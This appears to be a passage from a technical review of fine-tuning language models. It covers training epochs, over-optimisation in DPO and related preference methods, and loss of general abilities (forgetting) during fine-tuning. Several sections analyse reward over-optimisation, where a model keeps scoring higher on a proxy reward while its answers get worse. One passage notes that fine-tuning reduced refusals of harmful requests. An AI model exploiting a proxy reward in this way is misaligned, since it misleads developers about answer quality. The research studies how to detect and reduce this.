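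Validation loss picked a good epoch, but the choice mattered little among the epochs compared. On HumanEval+, which has 164 problems, the second and third epochs differ by about one problem, whereas fine-tuning for any of these lengths raised the score by about ten points from 0.851. On MBPP+, Fithian and colleagues estimate the advantage of the second epoch over the third at 0.012, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.001 to 0.024.

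Validation loss may have worked here because the measure gives the model 100 attempts. With that many attempts, a model benefits from trying different approaches, but one that has become overconfident tends to repeat the same approach. Validation loss also penalises overconfidence. A developer who shows users a single answer has less reason to care about variety and may prefer a model that reliably gives its best answer.

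The results of Kopiczko and colleagues give this explanation mixed support. Between 16 and 32 epochs, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, but the share of problems it solved at least once in several attempts fell from 70.9 to 61.6 per cent. For Olmo3-7B, however, that share rose from 68.5 to 73.7 per cent.

### Answer length and the starting model

A model's growing confidence may help long answers more than short ones. Suppose a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each token. It would complete 98 per cent of 200-token answers without one, but only 37 per cent of 10,000-token answers. Cutting the risk to a tenth would raise those figures to 99.8 and 90 per cent. This exaggerates the effect, because real models can often correct their mistakes, but it shows how a small gain in reliability could matter far more in long reasoning than in a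 short reply to a customer. In the data of O'Neill and colleagues, the average answer ranged from 167 tokens for support to about 3,000 for docs.

O'Neill and colleagues base their advice about new data on validation loss, while the case for repetition rests on accuracy, so the two may not conflict. In all 12 of their comparisons, training on 10,000 different examples gave a lower validation loss than repeating 5,000, with the same number of examples processed. The average reduction was 16 per cent. Kopiczko and colleagues also found that more repetition raised validation loss, but they preferred it because it improved accuracy. O'Neill and colleagues did score the customer tasks in these larger runs, but on only 50 examples each, too few to show much about whether the new data gave better answers.

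The starting model probably matters as well. Ren and colleagues used models without instruction tuning, the stage in which developers train a model to carry out requests. Their Qwen3-8B-Base scored only 55 per cent on IFEval before fine-tuning, with each instruction counted separately. O'Neill and colleagues report 78 per cent under a stricter rule that gives credit only when a model follows every instruction in a prompt. Their models had most likely been through instruction tuning already, so they had more instruction-following ability to lose. Extra epochs on good demonstrations can improve this ability in a model that does not yet follow instructions well, even though they weaken it in a finished assistant.

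### A cost that appears in later training

Repeating training data can also do damage that a test at the end of fine-tuning does not reveal. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One version was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each, with the same number of updates. The first solved 95.4 per cent of 221 held-out problems and the second solved 94.6 per cent. Sheikh then gave both models one epoch of SFT on unrelated everyday instructions. The model trained on repeated solutions fell to 86.0 per cent, while the other stayed at 94.8 per cent.

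A third model trained equally often on the same 579 problems, but with a new solution each time, scored 95.0 per cent after the instruction training, so having fewer problems did not cause the damage. The damage recurred in further runs and in other models, but its size varied so much that Sheikh claims only the direction of the effect. Sheikh also tested recovery in models that had been through a harsher later stage, either brief instruction training at three times the learning rate or equally brief training, at the same high rate, on giving only the answers to programming puzzles. Five updates of further training on reasoning restored almost all the accuracy these models had lost.

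The model trained on repeated solutions showed a slight sign of the problem before the later training began. It gave the original model's solutions about 10 per cent less probability per token, which would raise validation loss on such text by about 0.1. But the change in probabilities alone did not predict the later loss of accuracy. Another model, trained without repetition, became three-quarters as overconfident as the first but kept its accuracy through both of the harsher stages.

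## Over-optimisation in preference fine-tuning

In preference fine-tuning, a model can keep improving on its training objective after its answers have stopped getting better. In slides for a course on RLHF, Lambert describes over-optimisation as a problem of measurement rather than generalisation, because the reward model's scores keep rising, even on held-out data, but no longer reflect what users want. DPO runs show the same pattern even though DPO has no separate reward model, partly because of the shape of the loss.

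### A gap without a limit

For each pair, the DPO loss depends only on a gap, which is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability since the start of training minus the change in the rejected answer's. The gap is measured in nats, and a rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7. With β at 0.1, the loss is 0.693 at a gap of zero, 0.127 at 20 and 0.007 at 50. Widening the gap by one more nat lowers the loss by about 0.05 at zero, 0.012 at 20 and 0.0007 at 50, so the incentive to widen it shrinks but never reaches zero.

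A model can reach a gap of 20 nats through small changes in the probability of each token. If both answers have 200 tokens, it needs only to make each token in the chosen answer 5 per cent more likely and each token in the rejected answer 5 per cent less likely.

The setting β is supposed to limit the gap, and does so when annotators disagree. If 80 out of 100 people prefer the chosen answer, the loss for that pair is lowest at a gap of about 14 with β at 0.1, and at about 2.8 with β at 0.5. If all 100 agree, a wider gap always gives a lower loss, whatever the value of β. If a data set has one verdict per pair, every pair looks unanimous, even where a second annotator would have disagreed. Contradictory verdicts on similar pairs can restore some of the limit. Otherwise, the number and size of the training steps limit the gap.

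This is the main argument for identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the DPO loss with the squared distance between the gap and a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with IPO and SLiC, whose loss for a pair is zero once the gap reaches the target. In the paper's formulation, the target is 1/β, which gives the following losses at β = 0.1:

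| Gap in nats | DPO | SLiC | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0 | 16 |

With a target gap of 10, IPO penalises a gap of 20 as much as a gap of 0, and further training should reduce the larger gap towards 10. SLiC neither widens nor narrows a gap that has passed the target.

### When both answers become less likely

A gap of 20 nats gives the same loss however it arises, for all three methods. The chosen answer might gain 10 nats while the rejected one loses 10, or the chosen answer might lose 10 nats while the rejected one loses 30. In the second case, the chosen answer becomes about 22,000 times less likely.

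The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so any probability that the chosen and rejected answers together lose must go to other answers. For the question about returning a used kettle, it might go to an equally good answer with different wording, or to "Yes, always", which no annotator has seen. Researchers call a fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement".

Preference fine-tuning often makes the preferred answers less likely. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tracked the likelihood of the preferred answers in four preference data sets during IPO training. In every experiment, these answers became less likely than under the SFT model, most clearly when the model trained on a fixed set of answers.

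Rafailov and colleagues explain why the loss permits this. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison in which the first beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. If the reference model gives those two answers equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained model does too. The trained model can give each of them 50 per cent, or give each of them 0.5 per cent and the third answer 99 per cent, and the loss is the same. Real data sets cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so they leave far more room for probability to move to answers outside the data.

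The same researchers tested the idea on a small network that chose one of three actions at each of several steps. They trained it first on three demonstrated sequences and then on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved much of the probability to a few sequences that were not in the training data. Repeated DPO runs with the same settings distributed the probability differently.

However, some displacement is normal even in a successful run. Developers usually train the reference model on the chosen answers first, so those answers resemble what the reference model itself would write. On average, a model gives its own typical answers at least as high a log-probability as any other model does. Moving away from the reference model therefore tends to make the chosen answers less likely. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted answer quality against the size of this fall, quality rose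 at first and declined only after the fall passed a certain point. A developer who stopped as soon as the chosen answers lost probability would probably stop too early.

### Stopping early and penalising drift

The first careful measurements of over-optimisation come from training with a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human ratings by using a large "gold" reward model instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

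The gold score rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the runs. The score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. A larger proxy reward model had a smaller $b$, so its peak was higher and came later. The size of the language model made little difference to where the peak came.

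Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier, but at any given KL divergence the score was the same with or without the penalty. They concluded that the penalty acted much like early stopping. This resembles the match between early stopping and an L2 penalty in linear regression, but the KL penalty finding comes from one set-up, and they warn that it may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. At the same KL divergence, the penalty also raised the proxy score without raising the gold score, so the proxy overstated the quality of the answers more than it did without the penalty.

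Training a reward model for four epochs instead of one left the final gold score unchanged, whereas one epoch on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Over-optimisation arises partly because a reward model trained on limited comparisons generalises poorly to answers unlike those in its training data. Lambert's distinction between measurement and generalisation is therefore not absolute.

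Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much further a model can safely move when there are more comparisons. In their theory, the possible answers differ in quality at random, following a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. With $M$ comparisons, of which a fraction $p$ is relevant to a given prompt, and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in quality can't exceed

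$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting errors in the reward model. If every comparison is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the logarithm only from 7.6 to 14.5. This nearly doubles the largest useful KL divergence and raises the greatest possible gain by about 38 per cent.

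Aouad and colleagues' formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in results across experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion weights. They either sampled many answers and kept the one with the highest score, or reweighted the model's probabilities towards high-scoring answers, but did not vary the number of training steps. Their limit does not translate directly into a stopping step, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than picking the best of many samples.

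### How early DPO can peak

Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same rise and fall in methods without a reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights on 92,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries, after SFT on the same task. For each size they used DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β. GPT-4 judged whether each model's summaries were better than those in the data set.

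All three methods over-optimised. Across values of β, win rates rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. The formula from reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact form of the curve is uncertain. The smallest model drifted furthest and began to get worse almost immediately. The largest was more robust and showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. IPO also generally kept the KL divergence lower, which supports the argument for a fixed target.

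The decline often began within the first epoch. With weak penalties, most of the largest models did best in the first quarter of the epoch, and the smaller models followed a similar pattern. At a batch size of 128, a quarter of an epoch is about 180 steps, and the learning rate was at its full value for only about the last 30 of them.

These figures locate the peak only roughly. The researchers evaluated four checkpoints before the end of the epoch, on 256 prompts each, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points for a win rate near 50 per cent, so a small difference between neighbouring checkpoints could be due to chance. The overall pattern is much less likely to be due to chance, because it recurred across methods and model sizes, and for DPO and SLiC on a different model and data set.

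The usual training statistics did not reveal the decline. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between the win rate and how accurately a model ranked the pairs. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models were better at both. The loss did not predict the win rate any better. Longer answers did not fully explain the over-optimisation, since DPO with a length correction over-optimised too.

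### Fixed answers and fresh ones

Experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest that stopping at the early peak does not recover everything that preference training could have achieved. They compared offline training, which uses a fixed set of answer pairs, with online training, in which the model generates new pairs as it learns and a preference model picks the better answer in each. Both used the IPO loss and ultimately relied on the same original preference data.

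With both online and offline training, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, on all four data sets. Online training generally did better at the same KL divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on every data set, by a wide margin for summarisation and helpfulness and a smaller one for the other two. It did better even though only the offline runs had their learning rate, β and number of steps tuned. Early stopping could prevent the decline in an offline model, but the model's win rate remained below the online peak.

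The researchers then saved all the answers from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. This barely helped on most data sets, so the advantage of online training did not come simply from the variety of answers. The order seems to matter, because each judgement in online training is about answers written by the current model. Offline models ranked the fixed pairs correctly 60 to 70 per cent of the time, while online models stayed below about 50 per cent but still wrote better answers.

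*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that also bears on early stopping. Near the start of training, the DPO loss is approximately a constant, minus a term that grows with the gap, plus a term proportional to the gap squared. When the pairs come from the current model, minimising the squared term has the same effect on average as a KL penalty. In offline training, the pairs come from the reference model at best. The two models are identical at the first step, so the squared term acts as a KL penalty at first, but it becomes less accurate as the models move apart and the penalty starts to be needed. Eventually it can push probability towards answers that neither the data nor the reference model would support. On this account, an offline run is safest in its early steps.

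### The checkpoint with the lowest loss

Barla and colleagues make the most direct case against early stopping in DPO. They took four SFT models, three with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion, and trained them on UltraFeedback, a data set of GPT-4-scored answers from several language models. After every epoch, they compared each model with its starting point on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, using Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge.

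With plain DPO, the win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. The win rate was generally better where the validation loss was higher, so stopping at the lowest validation loss gave a worse model than training for longer would have.

As in SFT, growing confidence can raise the validation loss even when the model makes no more mistakes. Suppose a model ranks 70 per cent of the held-out pairs correctly and the gap is the same size for every pair, whether the ranking is right or wrong. With β at 0.1, the validation loss is 0.62 for a gap of 5, reaches its minimum of 0.61 at about 8.5, and rises to 0.73 at 20, which is worse than before training. The loss is lowest when the model's confidence matches its accuracy at ranking other models' answers, but the model's own answers need not be best at that point.

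This also helps explain why the developers of Zephyr, a 2023 chat model, found that DPO models that had overfitted their training pairs did no worse on chat benchmarks. Barla and colleagues used a Zephyr model after SFT as one of their starting models, and its win rate also kept rising for a while under DPO before it fell.

The newer results confirm the rise and fall that Rafailov and colleagues described, but the peak came after whole epochs instead of a fraction of one. The later experiment used larger and more recent models, LoRA, a learning rate twenty times as high, a different task and a different judge, so the reason for the difference is unclear. A rule of stopping DPO within the first quarter of an epoch does not carry over from one set-up to another.

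### Whether developers can monitor the win rate

A developer can monitor the quality of a model's answers during training by saving a checkpoint after every epoch, having it answer a set of prompts, and asking a judge to compare the answers. The developer can then keep the best checkpoint. Barla and colleagues compared checkpoints this way in their own experiments, using 805 prompts, but they rule out early stopping because they say it is impossible to monitor answer quality during training.

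Generating and judging the answers took about 30 minutes on one recent GPU for a model with 8 billion weights, or 1.25 hours on an older one. An epoch of ordinary training on the full data set took 3.6 hours, so checking once per epoch would add roughly a seventh to a third to the training time. The evaluation times are for the paper's own method, which runs several models at once, so a single DPO model should need less. The added time would grow quickly if the peak came early and a developer had to check every few dozen steps.

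The objection is sounder as a point about precision. With 805 prompts, a win rate of 75 per cent has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a difference of one or two points between checkpoints is weak evidence that one is better. The judge is also only a proxy for users and may favour long or confident answers. Still, choosing among a handful of checkpoints exploits the judge's weaknesses far less than training against a reward model for thousands of steps would.

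### An ensemble that has to agree

Barla and colleagues propose an alternative called PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation). It divides the preference pairs into two or more equal parts and trains a separate set of LoRA matrices on each, using a slightly modified DPO loss and the same frozen base model. At each step of generating an answer, PEPO takes the lowest probability that any of the resulting models assigns to each possible next token, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one.

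Suppose two models give the tokens A, B and C these probabilities:

| Token | First model | Second model | Lower value | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

Token A keeps a high probability because both models give it a high probability. Token C had become fairly likely only in the second model, so combining the models removes most of that increase. Where the data don't determine which answers are good, models trained on different pairs are unlikely to drift towards the same unsupported answers, so requiring the models to agree removes much of the drift.

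When the numbers of prompts and answers are finite, PEPO provably performs nearly as well as any other model whose answers the data cover well. Comparable guarantees for DPO require the data to cover every possible answer, including ones that no sensible model would give.

In the experiments, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off instead of falling as DPO's did. PEPO also beat two earlier methods for reducing over-optimisation: χ²PO, which uses a stricter penalty than KL divergence, and SFT+DPO, which adds an SFT term to the loss. The comparison used each method's best epoch.

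| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | SFT+DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

They chose each epoch by its win rate, so this comparison already includes the kind of early stopping they call impossible. Overtraining of the rival methods therefore does not fully explain PEPO's lead. However, the comparison leaves out plain DPO, so it does not show how much PEPO gains over DPO stopped at its best epoch.

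PEPO's stability may be partly due to shorter training. With three models, each trains on a third of the pairs, so at the same batch size it takes as many steps in three epochs as a DPO model takes in one. Comparing PEPO with DPO at equal numbers of steps would show how much of the benefit comes from the agreement rule.

The method also has drawbacks. Every model in the ensemble must run for each new token. Using too many models lowers the win rate, since each has less data to learn from; two were enough for the 7-billion-weight models and three for the Llama model. PEPO also does not produce a single set of weights that a developer could train further, so it is suitable only as the last stage of training.

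### Reweighting pairs and adjusting the penalty

Nguyen and colleagues use a single model and multiply each pair's loss by the product of two ratios. The first is the chosen answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model, and the second is the same ratio for the rejected answer. The weighted loss estimates what the loss would be on answers from the current model, without having to generate any. They cap the product so that a few pairs don't dominate.

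This weighting distinguishes the two cases, which have the same DPO loss. If the chosen answer has gained 10 nats and the rejected one has lost 10, the product is 1 and the pair keeps its full weight. If the chosen answer has lost 10 nats and the rejected one has lost 30, the product is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The pair then has practically no further influence, so in effect training stops early for that pair while it continues for others.

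Nguyen and colleagues report that the method reduces over-optimisation, especially when β is small, and outperforms other methods designed to do so. Their proof assumes that the answers in the data come from the reference model, which is not true of data sets such as UltraFeedback, whose answers come from many other models.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, instead change β during training, adjusting it separately for each pair at every step. They extrapolate from the outputs of the current and reference models to estimate how clearly the model would separate the two answers if β were slightly lower or higher. If the separation improves steadily as β falls, they use the lower value for that pair, and if it improves as β rises, they use the higher one. DPO already computes both sets of outputs, so this needs no extra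 runs of either model.

Earlier methods were coarser. β-DPO sets a single penalty strength for each batch, and TR-DPO periodically replaces the reference model with the current one. Lee and colleagues report that their method outperforms both, as well as DPO and most of its other variants, on general chat benchmarks. It also achieved a better trade-off between quality and KL divergence than TR-DPO. But it can lower the penalty as well as raise it, and the average over each batch becomes the starting value for the next. The method sets no upper limit on the divergence, so a developer still has to decide when to stop training.

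## Loss of general capabilities

A fine-tuned model can keep improving on new examples of its task while getting worse at other things. For example, a shop's customer-service model might answer new questions about returns perfectly but translate a letter or add up an invoice less well than before. This loss is called forgetting, although the earlier abilities may be unused rather than gone. Developers can detect classical overfitting with held-out examples of the task, but they have to test for forgetting separately because those examples don't measure other abilities.

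Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured both overfitting and forgetting. They pretrained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on general web text, then trained them further on small collections of one kind of text, such as scientific papers or emails. The validation loss on the new text fell and then rose, while the loss on the pretraining text rose throughout. The models were therefore already forgetting while they were still getting better at predicting unseen examples of the new text.

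### The argument for an early checkpoint

The argument for early stopping assumes that forgetting grows with the number of training steps and that the model learns most of the task before most of the forgetting happens. If both are true, an early checkpoint keeps most of the new skill and most of the old ones.

The first premise usually holds, but in Ren and colleagues' long training runs on mathematics solutions, several scores fell below the starting model's and later recovered.

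The second premise depends on the shape of the curve when ability lost is plotted against task performance gained, with one point for each checkpoint. If the curve is nearly flat at first and then steep, stopping before the bend gives most of the gain with little forgetting. If it is a straight line, every unit of gain comes with the same amount of forgetting, so stopping early reduces both in proportion.

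Researchers compare methods using a frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. Early stopping can produce a model elsewhere on the same frontier, better on one measure and worse on the other, or a combination that longer training would not have reached.

### A constant exchange rate

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) provides the evidence against the second premise. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA on Llama 2 7B chat, which had already had instruction and safety training. There were two data sets: OpenOrca, which contains instructions with answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a set of 100 news articles published after the model's release. Each run lasted 260 steps, with 32 new examples per step and a LoRA rank between 8 and 256.

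To measure forgetting, Kalajdzievski ran the fine-tuned model on Wikipedia articles and computed its loss on the tokens that the original model would have predicted, whatever the articles contained. This quantity, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{f}}$, rises whenever the fine-tuned model moves away from the original model's predictions. It turned out to be close to a linear function of the fine-tuning loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}}$:

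$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{f}} = -c_{\text{f,ft}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}} + s_{\text{f,ft}}$$

The fitted constants were $c_{\text{f,ft}} = 1.73$ and $s_{\text{f,ft}} = 2.05$ for OpenOrca, and 1.06 and 3.13 for the news articles. The line explained 94.5 per cent of the variation on OpenOrca and 97.4 per cent on the news articles. A fall of 0.1 in the fine-tuning loss at any point in the run therefore came with a rise in forgetting of about 0.17 on OpenOrca and 0.11 on the news articles.

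The fine-tuning loss itself followed a power law in the number of trained weights $P$ and the number of steps $N$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}} = s_{\text{ft}} + c_{\text{ft}}\,\big[(b_{\text{ft}}/N)^{\beta_{\text{ft}}} + (a_{\text{ft}}/P)^{\alpha_{\text{ft}}}\big]^{\rho}$$

The remaining symbols are fitted constants. Forgetting follows a curve of the same form with the sign reversed, so it rises as the loss falls. For OpenOrca, the two fitted curves give approximately these values:

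| LoRA rank | Step | Fine-tuning loss | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 100 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 260 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 256 | 50 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 256 | 260 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

With 32 times as many trained weights, the model reaches roughly the same loss in 50 steps instead of 100, and by then it has forgotten about as much. Kalajdzievski concludes that neither early stopping nor changing the number of trained weights can avoid forgetting. Either one reduces it only by making the model learn less.

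### Where the straight line may not hold

Kalajdzievski studied only training before overfitting, reasoning that developers stop there in practice. The line can't continue far beyond that point, because it would imply that the model recovers what it has forgotten once the loss on held-out task examples starts to rise. In Bethune and colleagues' runs, the pretraining loss kept rising instead. Steps after the minimum validation loss therefore add forgetting without lowering that loss. The analysis also excludes the first 50 steps as a warm-up period, so it doesn't show whether the model forgets less for a given drop in loss at the very start.

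Even if the loss that measures forgetting rises linearly as fine-tuning loss falls, the relationship between forgetting and answer quality may not be linear. If the assistant's replies stop improving at a fine-tuning loss of 0.72, training further to 0.68 causes more forgetting without improving the replies.

The measure of forgetting also counts changes that may do no harm. After 200 steps of training on OpenOrca, one model's accuracy on hard multiple-choice science questions fell only from 54.1 to 52.0 per cent, but it gave the same answer as the original model on just 67.2 per cent of them. Kalajdzievski takes this as evidence that benchmark scores hide forgetting, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. It could also mean that the original model was guessing on many questions and the new one guesses differently.

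A single number also doesn't show which abilities are at risk, because that can depend on the training data. Training on the news articles damaged performance on the science questions much more than training on OpenOrca did, but training on OpenOrca reduced refusals more. The original model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests, the news model 24 and the OpenOrca model 16.

The line also fits much less well across training methods. Kalajdzievski tried several others on OpenOrca, including full fine-tuning, training only the top three layers, and IA3, which trains about a million weights. The original line explained only 18.5 per cent of the variation in forgetting among them, while the formula that includes the number of trained weights explained 87.1 per cent. The original line underestimated the forgetting from IA3 and from training the top layers. Two models with the same fine-tuning loss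 can therefore have forgotten different amounts, so a better training method could reduce forgetting at the same loss even if there is no better stopping point.

### Early stopping against other remedies

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared early stopping with alternative ways to reduce the alignment tax, which is the loss of other abilities when developers train a model to be helpful and harmless. The main experiments took OpenLLaMA-3B, after supervised fine-tuning on conversations, and trained it further with rejection sampling. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the language model trained on those answers as if they were demonstrations. The reward model reflected people's preferences, but the language model never trained on preference pairs.

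As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and translation from French kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and fell later. A checkpoint from the middle of the run could therefore be better than the starting model at common sense but worse at translation, and no stopping point preserved every ability.

For early stopping, the researchers kept the checkpoints after two, four, six and eight rounds. These checkpoints had lost less general capability than the final model but also had a lower reward. The same was true of models trained with penalties on weight changes, with LoRA, or with a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs.

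Nearly all of these methods had a worse trade-off frontier than model averaging, in which the developer trains to the end and then takes a weighted average of the model's weights from before and after training. Averaging requires no further training, and the developer can try several mixing ratios and keep the best. In separate experiments with reinforcement learning, averaging also gave a much better trade-off than a stronger KL penalty.

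In the linear model of early stopping, an early checkpoint has learned strong patterns almost fully and weak ones hardly at all, whereas averaging the weights from before and after training shrinks every change by the same proportion. Lin and colleagues offer another explanation of why averaging helps, based on a simplified classifier. The models before and after training rely on partly different features of the input, and the averaged model can use both, which helps most where the old and new tasks need similar features. They expected this to apply mainly to the layers nearest the input, which deal with basic properties of words. When they averaged only the first eight of the 26 layers, both the reward and the old abilities improved.

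That finding led Lin and colleagues to average different blocks of layers in different proportions, which they also tried on Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained with DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4's answers rose from 8.1 to 9.3 per cent, its reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. These gains are small, and the win rate is uncertain by about a point, but the averaged model did no worse on any measure. They compared it only with the finished model, so stopping DPO early might have achieved something similar.

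### Adding a little pretraining data

A more direct remedy is to mix some of the model's original training text into the fine-tuning data. Bethune and colleagues did this in 1,500 runs of full fine-tuning, across five model sizes, 12 kinds of text and between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of new text. They trained the models on raw text, not on demonstrations or preference pairs. They kept each model's checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so they were already using the classical early-stopping rule.

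Without pretraining data, the models at those checkpoints had still forgotten a good deal. The pretraining loss after fine-tuning followed

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}}^{0} + A\,\frac{D_{\text{ft}}^{\beta}}{((1+Bp)N)^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}}^{0}$ is the pretraining loss before fine-tuning, $D_{\text{ft}}$ is the number of different tokens of new text, and $p$ is the share of pretraining data in the mixture. $N$ is now the number of model weights, and the other symbols are constants fitted separately for each kind of text ($\beta$ is unrelated to the DPO setting). The average prediction error was about 0.5%.

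$D_{\text{ft}}$ is in the numerator, so the model forgets more when it is fine-tuned on more text. With more text, the model takes longer to overfit, so the validation loss reaches its minimum later and the weights have more time to drift. A developer who collects more data and stops at the lowest validation loss will end up with a model that is better at the task but has forgotten more.

The next table gives the middle term of the formula, calculated from the published constants for 30 million tokens of new text.

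| New text | 41 million weights, no pretraining data | 41 million weights, 1% | 1.27 billion weights, no pretraining data | 1.27 billion weights, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 1.8 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| Scientific papers | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Wikipedia | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Mixing 1% pretraining data into the fine-tuning data removed nearly all of the forgetting term for mathematics, which is very unlike general web text, but only half of it for Wikipedia, where the model forgot less to begin with. The added data hardly changed the lowest validation loss on the new text, and sometimes reduced it when new text was scarce. In one run, the 1% was only about 600,000 tokens. Mixing therefore improves the trade-off between general capabilities and task performance, since the model keeps more of its old knowledge without becoming worse at the task.

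Mixing in pretraining data does not remove the constant $E$, which adds about 0.05 to the loss on every kind of text. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Pretraining ends with a very low rate, and fine-tuning at a higher one undoes part of the benefit of that low rate, even if the model trains only on pretraining data.

Lin and colleagues had less success with the same remedy. They mixed in up to four times as much pretraining data as alignment data, which beat model averaging on reading comprehension but not on common sense or translation. They point out that such a sample is still a tiny fraction of the 1.2 trillion tokens used in pretraining, so it may contain few examples of a particular ability. Bethune and colleagues measured the average loss over all pretraining text, which could stay low even if the model lost an ability that few of those texts require. Many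 developers can't use the method anyway, because companies that release models often keep the pretraining data private.

### Training on the model's own answers

The choice of training answers also affects the frontier. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, with different settings, on mathematics, science questions or software tool use. For mathematics and science, the SFT demonstrations came from other models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. The researchers tested each trained model on its new task and on six unrelated benchmarks.

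Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task and left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, even without a KL penalty. SFT reached similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting.

A small experiment with images of handwritten digits helps explain the difference. A network had to classify each digit as even or odd by outputting any digit of the same kind, so for a 4 the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. Suppose the network starts by giving each of the ten digits a probability of 10 per cent. If every even digit is labelled 0 in the training data, SFT moves all the probability to 0, and the KL divergence from the starting model reaches 2.3. Doubling the probability of each even digit to 20 per cent also makes every answer correct, but the divergence is only 0.69. Reinforcement learning tends towards the smaller change because it can only reinforce answers that the model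 already produces.

In this experiment, KL divergence on the new task explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting when measured from the starting model to the trained one, and 93 per cent when measured in the direction used for DPO. The size of the change in the weights explained at most 58 per cent. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 per cent. Steps that changed the output probabilities more also tended to reduce performance on the old task more, so the number of steps alone is a poor measure of how much a model has forgotten.

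Shenfeld and colleagues then worked out which correct labels would keep the divergence smallest and used them for SFT. The model forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning, so the forgetting depended on how far the training answers were from the model's own, rather than on SFT itself.

This matters for preference fine-tuning because most DPO runs use a fixed set of answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, a preference loss without a reference model, on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the science questions. Its trade-off resembled that of SFT. When the model trained only on its own correct answers, the trade-off resembled that of reinforcement learning. Forgetting was thus reduced by using the model's own answers rather than by learning from incorrect ones. The comparison covers one task and one model, and DPO's reference model might limit forgetting in a way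 that SimPO does not.

This account does not easily explain the rejection sampling results of Lin and colleagues, whose model also trained on its own answers but still lost considerable general capability. The difference may lie in the reward. A reward for correctness provides no further training signal once the model's answers are right, but there is always a best answer among 32, so each of the ten rounds moves the model further from its starting point. On-policy training probably limits forgetting only as long as it keeps the KL divergence small.

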